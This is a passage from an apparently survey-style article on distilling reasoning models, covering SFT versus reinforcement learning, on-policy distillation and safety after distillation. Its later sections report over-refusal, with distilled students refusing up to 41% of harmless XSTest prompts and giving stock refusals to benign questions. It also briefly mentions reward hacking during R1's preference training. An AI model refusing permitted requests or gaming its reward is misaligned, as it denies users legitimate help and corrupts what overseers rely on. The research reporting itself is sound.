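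More data still helped a great deal. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size had about 800 times as many examples and scored 72.6%. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on quantity, from more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such datasets. In most of them, the researchers changed one step in preparing the data, produced 31,600 examples, tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. With their best recipe, performance rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 316 to 31,600.

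The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples. OpenThinker3, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it, averaged 55.3 across twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. On AIME 2024, it scored 69.0%, while earlier models in the series scored 14.3% with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000 and 60.7% with a million. The recipes changed along with the number of examples, so the extra examples can't explain all of the improvement.

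Some of the team's other results go against common practice. For code, the student averaged 41.3 when trained on questions from the two best sources, but 36.4 when the same number of questions came from 16 sources. Having the teacher answer each question 16 times worked about as well as collecting many more questions. Discarding answers that looked wrong brought no significant benefit. When GPT checked the mathematics answers, the student averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 when the team discarded answers at random. A trace with a wrong ending can evidently still teach useful steps, at least when most of the traces are sound. If so, DeepSeek's strict selection of correct solutions may have mattered less than it seems, although Guha and colleagues worked with a smaller student and different data.

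### The strongest teacher is not always the best

Guha and colleagues compared three teachers on the same questions. R1 was the strongest overall, beating Alibaba's QwQ-32B by 9 points on a coding test, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of engineering entrance exams. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's traces did better than those trained on R1's, averaging 44.2 versus 41.6 with mathematics questions and 44.2 versus 42.3 with code questions. Students trained on traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, averaged only about 30.

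The team doesn't explain the result. QwQ-32B and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ-32B's traces may have been closer to what the student would have written itself. If so, the advantage might disappear with a Llama student.

Very small students have particular trouble. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. They did much better when trained on a mix of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers, than on either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites similar findings, including one that even a small amount of long-trace data made small students much worse.

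DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model seems to contradict this, since it scored 83.9% on MATH-500. But it was trained on 800,000 samples and started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. A small model may need that much training before it benefits from long traces. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In DeepSeek's early attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one did not improve meaningfully on AIME, because their longer answers became repetitive. A later run succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, which reached 22.3%.

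### Memorizing and generalizing

Students trained on traces might learn solutions without learning when to use them. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this by changing the rules after training. In one task, a model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

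Suppose a hand has a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king. The training rule counts the king as 10, so $3 \times 4 + 10 + 2$ makes 24. If the king counts as 13, the same formula gives 27, and the model has to find another, such as $2 \times 4 + 13 + 3$. The second task is street navigation. The model trains with compass directions, then has to use "left" and "right". In both tasks a program checks the outcome and supplies the reward.

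The team used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can also process images. These are its success rates under the new rules, which count individual steps for navigation.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
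| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT made the model worse every time. In navigation, it nearly wiped out the model's existing ability, leaving a score of 1.3%. The model was probably still answering "north" when the prompt told it to use "left" and "right".

Chu and colleagues tested only two narrow tasks, which isn't enough to establish the general claim in their title. They trained on a single rule per task, which makes it easy for SFT to memorize, while R1's students learned from hundreds of thousands of varied problems. Reinforcement learning also improved the card results by only three or four points, and it needed SFT beforehand because the model's output format was otherwise too unstable for the training to work. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better but attributes the difference partly to the data, and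 says developers can reduce it by filtering the examples. It also notes that SFT on a teacher's output sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning, particularly with small models.

### Reinforcement learning on the same questions

DeepSeek's comparison used different training data for the two methods. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, used the same questions for both. They trained models from several families by reinforcement learning or by SFT on a teacher's solutions, and averaged the models' results on three mathematics tests. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

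Reinforcement learning did better in every case except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the researchers treat as an outlier. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best, but they only had enough computing power to test that combination on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

A large difference between the teachers may explain why this result seems to reverse DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's student copied a model far better than anything the student became through its own reinforcement learning. A student of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen had much less to gain from copying, and practice on the same questions could improve it more. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, distillation works better when the teacher is far ahead of the student, and reinforcement learning works better when the teacher is only moderately ahead.

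To see why the combination works, it helps to count more than one attempt. Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Imagine a test with two problems. After reinforcement learning, a model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. After distillation, it would have solved the first 50% of the time and the second 20%.

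| Training | Pass@1, averaged | Pass@10, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |
| Distillation | 35% | 95% |

The first model is more accurate, but extra attempts hardly help it. The distilled model fails more often but can solve both problems. In their experiments, Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern, with reinforcement learning raising accuracy more and distillation raising pass@k more at high $k$.

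The proposed explanation is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning have different training objectives. The SFT loss becomes very large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student learns to spread its probability over everything the teacher might do, including approaches it can't yet carry out reliably. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on approaches that already earn a reward, and may make a rare but correct approach even rarer.

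Distillation can therefore prepare a model for reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed, and without a success it learns nothing. If training on traces raises the rate to 20%, the chance is 97%. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model to solve the problem reliably. Results on larger models are consistent with this. Other teams made two models by running reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. In the comparison by Guha and colleagues, these averaged 52.9 and 51.6, about ten points more than the distilled model. OpenThinker3 scored slightly higher than both with SFT alone, so better traces can sometimes make up for the lack of reinforcement learning.

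Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models solve more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem, and that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained versions used. It found that distillation, by contrast, could bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it uses a curriculum, a planned order for the training problems.

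Javaheri and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics, and they acknowledge that the literature is divided. Still, a developer who can afford both methods has little reason to use only one.

### Was the Berkeley study wrong?

Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT would take either a better base model or far more imitation data, and R1's students had both. Their base models were about two years newer than LLaMA, and their 4.3 billion tokens of imitation data were almost 29 times the largest set in the Berkeley experiments. The students were also trained mainly on the kinds of problems DeepSeek then tested them on, so their training resembled the local imitation that had already worked in 2023.

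The results confirm the Berkeley team's conditions for success, but they refute a stronger claim that many readers took from the study, that copying transfers only style. With a capable base model and examples that show the working, SFT on another model's text produced large gains on tests that a program can mark, including competition problems, where sounding confident doesn't make an answer correct.

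Whether the students gained knowledge is less clear. DeepSeek tested them on mathematics, science and programming, but reported no test of factual recall, such as the short questions on which LLaMA scored lower after broad imitation. If their base models already had most of the facts they needed, the traces may mainly have taught them to use those facts in longer reasoning. Pretraining may also have supplied more of the reasoning than the word "latent" suggests. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web text used to train its own base model contains a lot of worked reasoning, including answers written by OpenAI's models.

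The results also don't show that copying can replace human feedback. The comparisons in mathematics and code were between copying and training with rewards that need no human opinion, and no such rewards exist for a letter of condolence or a request for advice. For those tasks, DeepSeek went back to preferences, and had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of answers. It trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs and used that model in the last 400 steps of R1's training, stopping there because longer training encouraged reward hacking. R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 over the final round of reinforcement learning, while its AIME score rose by less than two points.

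The preferences came from a model, so this was AI feedback, but it had the usual effect of preference training. R1's small students learned from data that DeepSeek had collected before that round of training. They may have inherited some preferences through the general samples, many of which came from DeepSeek-V3's training set. DeepSeek did not publish AlpacaEval scores for these students.

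## Letting the teacher score the student's own answers word by word

R1's small students learned from complete solutions that a stronger model had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions itself, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point.

### One training step

The student answers a prompt. The teacher then processes the prompt and the answer in a single pass, which takes far less computing than writing an answer, and returns its probability for each token the student chose. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. After an ordinary reinforcement learning update, the student writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

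On average, this reduces the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities $p$ and the teacher's probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \frac{p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{q(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}\right]$$

Ordinary imitation reduces the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, which averages over answers that the teacher wrote.

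Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the student's answer so far is "The capital of Australia is". The last column shows the student's probabilities after one update that covers all three words, with a step size of 1.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Reward | Student after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 30% | 90% | 1.10 | 57% |
| Sydney | 60% | 8% | −2.01 | 33% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 2% | −1.61 | 9% |

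The divergence at this position falls from 1.04 to 0.37. SFT would also make "Canberra" more likely, because the teacher writes it nine times in ten, but the rest of those examples would continue from the right city. In on-policy distillation, a student that has written "Sydney" has to continue from there, and the teacher's probabilities show whether its next words are a sensible continuation.

The two divergences also differ when the student is too weak to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two good words 49% each and a bad word 2%. One student gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, and another gives them 97%, 2% and 1%. The forward divergence is lower for the first student (0.42 against 1.25), because the second almost never writes one of the good words. The reverse divergence is lower for the second (0.59 against 0.90), because it rarely writes the bad word. Training on the reverse divergence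 therefore tends to produce a student that reliably writes one acceptable answer but with less variety.

### Why score every token

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own mistakes, but it usually gives a whole attempt a single score. If a 5,000-token solution ends in the wrong number, every token gets the same negative signal, including those in correct steps. SFT provides a signal at every token, but on text the student didn't write. On-policy distillation provides a signal at every token of the student's own text.

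Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a company blog post from October 2025, illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest scores to tokens that began the phrases that led to the mistake. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the earlier tokens. Since the scores don't depend on the final answer, a developer can also train on unfinished attempts.

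### From small translation models to Qwen3

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general form of the method called generalized knowledge distillation. The developer chooses what fraction of the training answers the student writes and which divergence to reduce. The method is distillation on fixed text when that fraction is zero and fully on-policy when it is one. The teacher was a T5 model from Google with about 3 billion parameters, and the students were 4 to 38 times smaller. All had already been through SFT.

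With fully on-policy training, students improved on average 2.1 times as much as with the usual distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school mathematics. In summarization, on-policy training with 5% of the articles and no reference summaries beat standard distillation with all the articles and summaries. The best divergence varied by task. For example, forward divergence worked well for mathematics, while reverse divergence was much better for following general instructions. The benefit of training on the student's own answers therefore doesn't depend on using the reverse divergence.

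Alibaba used the method at a larger scale. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the largest models went through the full four stages of post-training. Six smaller ones, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, first went through SFT on the teachers' answers and then on-policy distillation from a 32-billion- or 235-billion-parameter model. The report also compares the second step with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point:

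| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for R1, reinforcement learning would have cost about $36,000 and on-policy distillation $3,600. In preliminary tests, Alibaba found that distilling the teacher's probabilities improved pass@64 as well as ordinary accuracy, so the students became more reliable without losing the ability to solve harder problems occasionally.

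Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open models. SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3 brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company extrapolated that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used 9 times less computing than that, or 30 times less if the developer would also have had to generate the SFT answers. However, nobody ran the longer SFT, and the initial SFT had already used more than twice as much computing as the on-policy stage.

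The company reported its largest saving in computing when it trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach the original base model. The student caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing, excluding what was used to train the teacher. Plain SFT was just as fast in the same-base tests by Zhang and colleagues, so the saving seems to come from copying a solution instead of searching for one, whichever way the student copies it.

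### Many teachers for one student

By 2026 developers were also using on-policy distillation to combine several of their own models. Reinforcement learning on one skill can make a model worse at another, so developers train a separate specialist model for each skill and use them all as teachers for one student. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models made this way.

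The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety, then distilled them into a student model with 309 billion parameters. These are some of the student's scores before and after distillation. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and BrowseComp tests whether it can find hard-to-find facts on the web.

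| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Xiaomi claims that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every area. That's roughly true of mathematics and coding, but the student closed only 32% of the gap on BrowseComp. It also got worse at creative writing, where the best teacher was the student's own earlier version.

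Running many teachers is also awkward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. They could not all fit on the GPUs together, so the team kept one loaded and swapped in the others when prompts needed them. Simpler methods may do nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed answers matched the multi-teacher method, and averaging the models' parameters recovered most of the gains. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that some teachers' skills transfer much better than others, and that merging the teachers' parameters into the student before distillation helps.

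### When a better teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a teacher's test scores don't reliably predict how much a student will learn from it. Their student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student closed more than 80% of the mathematics gap between itself and a teacher made from that same model by further reinforcement learning. It didn't improve at all when the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher.

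The researchers then reversed the roles, making the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning the student and its earlier version the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, it fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than the student. DeepSeek had trained both teachers on the same data, and their probabilities on the student's answers seem to have been nearly identical. The larger teacher had no different approach to teach, although it was better at carrying out its own.

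This method can also fail if the teacher's style of reasoning is too different from the student's. In successful runs, the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it barely changed. Starting with SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers brought the models closer together and improved the final results. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in the same order, with SFT first.

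The teacher's probabilities also become a less useful guide late in a long answer, because by then the teacher is continuing text unlike anything it would have written. Li and colleagues cut off the student's solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher was right 37 percentage points more often than the student after the first 1,000 tokens, but only two points more often after 16,000. Training worked best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable, and in the longest runs the instability began at the ends of the answers and spread towards the start.

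Tools make this worse, because one mistaken command can put false information into the text. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each step and gives less weight to steps where the gap has grown. If the gap doubles from the first step to the third, for example, the third step counts half as much. The 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.0 on four tests, compared with 36.3 for ordinary on-policy distillation, 25.9 for SFT and 25.4 for reinforcement learning. SOD also includes a reward for correct final answers, so the weighting may not explain the whole improvement. Even without the weighting, having the teacher score the student's own attempts worked clearly better than SFT or reinforcement learning.

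### When the student needs to practise at all

Zhang and colleagues' theory also covers students that can't represent the teacher exactly. For such students, on-policy training can do better than SFT even when errors can't build up over a long answer.

Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem with a shortcut 95% of the time and by slow steps 5% of the time, and the student can learn only the slow steps. Of 1,000 example solutions from the teacher, 950 would show a method the student can't learn. In on-policy distillation, the student would write its own solutions, some slow and some wrong. If the teacher gives a particular wrong method a probability of 0.1%, the slow method's probability is still 50 times higher, and training can use that difference.

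The theory requires the teacher's probabilities to favour correct answers among those the student can write, or at least to mislead only in ways the student can't follow. Li and colleagues show that this isn't enough in practice. Their failed 7-billion-parameter teacher gave correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones about as consistently as the successful teacher did, but the student didn't improve. They suspect that the teacher's scores for individual tokens pulled the student in conflicting directions, though they didn't test this. Developers therefore have to choose between a teacher similar to the student, which is easy to learn from but may offer little that SFT couldn't provide, and a very different one, which has more to teach but gives less usable scores.

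### Doing it without the teacher's probabilities

To use this method, a developer needs the teacher's probability for each token in text the student wrote. Anyone with the teacher's parameters can compute these probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide them. The method is therefore mainly useful to companies that own a strong model and people who can download one. It doesn't need much information from the teacher at each position. Li and colleagues found that a single probability, for the token the student chose, worked about as well as probabilities for 64 candidates.

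A closed model can still compare two of a student's answers, as in RLAIF, but that gives only one verdict per pair. Zhang and colleagues mention newer work that extends on-policy distillation to teachers that supply only text.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to get token-by-token scores from written examples alone. They use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher is given the question and an example answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

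On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time without an example and every time with one. The example largely gives away the answer, so the researchers also read 50 of the model's explanations and found the reasoning sound in all of them. In their experiments, the method beat SFT on new tasks and caused much less forgetting of old ones.

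An imitator could use ChatGPT's answers as the examples, but the scores would still come from the student's own model, so the student could learn only what it can work out from those examples. Zhong and colleagues tested a related version in which the model could see the correct solution. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 29.1, slightly above SFT but well below the 36.3 it reached with a real teacher's probabilities.

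### Does it carry over human feedback?

In theory it should. Suppose RLHF with a reward $r$ turned a starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into the teacher $q$, and training reached the exact solution. Then for any student $p$,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) - c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The expression in the large brackets is the RLHF objective. Reducing the divergence from the teacher is therefore equivalent to running the teacher's own RLHF on the student, without the human labels or the reward model. The student would also inherit the reward model's faults, such as a taste for long answers.

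The experiments are less conclusive. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B partly on internal company documents, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. So the method can restore assistant behaviour, at least when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. But the test mostly covers instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length, and a developer can also train a model to follow these without human preferences. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student picked up its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, but there is no evidence that the habit came from human feedback.

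Qwen3 comes closer to a test because Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 models partly with a reward model fitted to human preferences. The company also tested R1 and one of R1's students. Arena-Hard uses a model to compare answers to difficult user requests.

| Model | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing v3 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| R1's 32B student, SFT only | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.6 |
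| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 95.6 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT then on-policy distillation | 91.7 | 80.3 | 79.3 |

R1's student scored within about 7 points of R1 in mathematics but more than 30 points lower on both tests of open-ended answers. Qwen3-14B stayed within 7 points of the larger model on all three tests, so a small model can keep most of a larger model's performance on such tests. But the table doesn't show that on-policy training caused the difference, because R1's student had missed R1's last round of preference training, Alibaba doesn't give Qwen3-14B's scores before the on-policy step, and the base models differ.

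Xiaomi used models rather than people to judge helpfulness and safety, but its results are still mixed. After multi-teacher distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1, while its creative writing score fell. One of its teachers specialized in safety, but none of the twelve tests Xiaomi used to compare the student with its teachers measured safety.

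## Whether safe behaviour is copied along with the answers

Developers also use human feedback to make a model refuse harmful requests and admit what it doesn't know. A second model trained on the first one's answers might pick up some of this behaviour without human feedback of its own. Gudibande and colleagues tested whether this happens with toxic language, using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from web pages, some of which lead language models to produce insults or obscenity. Their imitation models continued each opening, and an automatic classifier, Perspective, scored the results for toxicity. As the team added more of ChatGPT's answers to the training data, the models' text became less toxic. The team attributes this to the models learning to abstain much as ChatGPT does.

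This test was favourable to imitation because untuned LLaMA had no safety training to lose. It also measured ordinary rudeness, not how the model responds to someone who wants help with a crime.

Anthropic is far more pessimistic in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a company post from February 2026. It accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude and warns that models made this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as building biological weapons. The post includes no safety test of a copied model, and Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses. But according to Anthropic, the laboratories mostly asked Claude for reasoning, coding and tool use, and answers to such prompts contain few refusals to copy. Imitators may also remove refusals on purpose, as the makers of GPT4All did in 2023.

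The two claims are compatible. The Berkeley team trained an unprotected model on ordinary conversations, including ChatGPT's refusals, while Anthropic worries about people who copy dangerous skills and leave the refusals out. Results between these extremes depend on the student's earlier and later training, and on how hard the test is.

### The safety of R1's students

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1's largest student model with Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-tuned model DeepSeek made it from. The table shows the percentage of cases counted as safe.

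| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1's 70B student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool for running code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than Llama on every test. R1 was not very safe either, so even a perfect copy would have done badly on most of the tests. OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 70 and 95 on the same tests, so a reasoning model can do much better.

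The student did beat Llama by 11 points in the first test's hate and toxicity category, which fits the Berkeley result. It was also slightly more likely than Llama to refuse harmless questions, so the training had not simply made it more willing to answer everything.

Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found that the same student gave unsafe answers to 12% of 1,260 test prompts, compared with 1.2% for o3-mini. The two models differ in too many ways for this gap to show the effect of copying.

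Results in Chinese were less one-sided. In work for the telecoms company China Unicom, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six of R1's students in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They compared each student with the instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. They then trained the students on about 50,000 further examples, a mixture of safety instructions and worked reasoning, and tested them again. These are the averages for the six models.

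| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | R1's students | Students after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies risky content in multiple-choice questions | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Refuses risky questions | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responds responsibly, with positive guidance | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Gives a harmful answer | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The China Unicom team concludes that distillation generally made the models less safe. For several of them, however, the first two columns don't compare the same model before and after distillation. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and the 8-billion-parameter Llama student from versions without instruction tuning. For these two, the columns compare similar base models trained in different ways. SFT on DeepSeek's data led to almost the same refusal rate as Alibaba's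 and Meta's own post-training, which is a fairly good result for copying.

The 70-billion-parameter student, which does allow a before-and-after comparison, improved on some measures in Chinese. It refused 55.1% of risky questions, up from 52.5%, and its harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. The team suggests that Llama had seen little Chinese text in pretraining and learned from the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data.

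The fall in harmful answers was also less general than it looks, because more than half of it comes from the smallest model, where the rate went from 15.8% to 7.1%. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students gave harmful answers to about 1% of the questions, while the instruction-tuned models of the same sizes gave none.

The students didn't match their teacher. China Unicom also published averages that include R1, which imply that R1 refused about 68% of the risky questions and gave harmful answers to less than 1%. One likely reason for the gap is that the students didn't go through R1's final round of reinforcement learning, which used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of similar safety training for the students.

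Distillation can either reduce or increase a model's adversarial robustness (its resistance to inputs designed to mislead it). *aiXamine* (2026) reports that distillation from R1 sharply reduced the robustness of Qwen2.5-14B, while the distillation method behind another model, Cogito, increased it. On 50 adversarial inputs, Cogito's internal activity was close to the original model's, while that of the model distilled from R1 had almost nothing in common with it. But those inputs came from a sentiment test, so this comparison can't explain what happens to refusals.

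### Losing refusals during harmless training

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss doesn't measure behaviour that is absent from the training data. If a dataset contains only mathematics, a model can stop refusing harmful requests without any increase in the loss.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though not as unsafe as models tuned on harmful examples. People wrote GSM8K's solutions, so the loss of safety isn't specific to imitating a stronger model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar loss in several model families when student models learned from a teacher's probabilities on harmless instructions.

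Adding refusals to the training data can make a student model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They used these answers to train three students that had already been through safety training, then tested the students on 3,150 new adversarial prompts. GPT-4o judged the students' answers, and was slightly harsher than human judges on a sample of 300. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, which was 3.1% for o1-mini.

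| Student | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained only on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The change in Llama after training on all the answers could be due to chance, but the other two models clearly became less safe. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA also made it less safe, with 19.8% of its answers unsafe.

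The team attributes part of the damage to o1-mini's more subtle answers. About a third of its replies were borderline cases, in which it discussed a sensitive subject, such as a controversial historical event, without giving dangerous help. o1-mini could judge how far to go, but a student that sees only the replies may learn to engage with such prompts without learning where to stop.

When the team kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. That dataset was also smaller, so some of the improvement may come from less training. All three students got worse at mathematics with either dataset. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 70% to about 62%.

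### Copying a refusal and knowing when to refuse

A model can refuse correctly in familiar cases without having a stable tendency to avoid harm that would also guide it in unfamiliar ones. Tests with plainly harmful requests mostly measure these refusals, which a developer can restore with little training. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough to make reasoning models much safer, with no loss of reasoning ability.

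Less direct requests are a better test of disposition. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two versions of R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student that had received extra safety training. Both handled every direct harmful request safely but were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful purpose. They also refused 41% and 36% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 1.6% before the extra training.

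XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model that refuses a third of them seems to be reacting more to the wording than to the danger. Mixing harmless examples into the safety data reduces this problem, according to *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. However, a model could still be learning better surface cues from those examples.

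R1's 70-billion-parameter student made a similar mistake before any extra safety training. When Zhou and colleagues asked it about Harry Potter's criminal history, it gave a stock refusal, saying it had no access to internal company information, although the question involved nothing confidential.

On-policy training doesn't necessarily solve this. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) tested self-distillation on a model that handles both images and text. In one version, the teacher copy of the model also received a set of written principles. The student scored over 99% on one safety benchmark, but its win rate for helpfulness against the original model was 25%, where 50% would be a tie. Its answers became shorter and more formulaic, and it attended less to the images.

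Some developers train models on the reasons for refusing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes SafeChain, a method in which the student copies a stronger model's long reasoning about safety. The paper contrasts this with training on short standard refusals, which can weaken a model's reasoning. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to recall written safety policies and reason about them, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that took safety into account.

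Zhou and colleagues noticed that R1 and its student usually refused a request when their reasoning traces included a check on whether it was safe, and complied when the traces did not. Training on traces may therefore teach a student how to decide whether to refuse, as well as how to word its answer. But a student can copy reasoning as superficially as it copies an answer, so the student still needs testing on unfamiliar cases.

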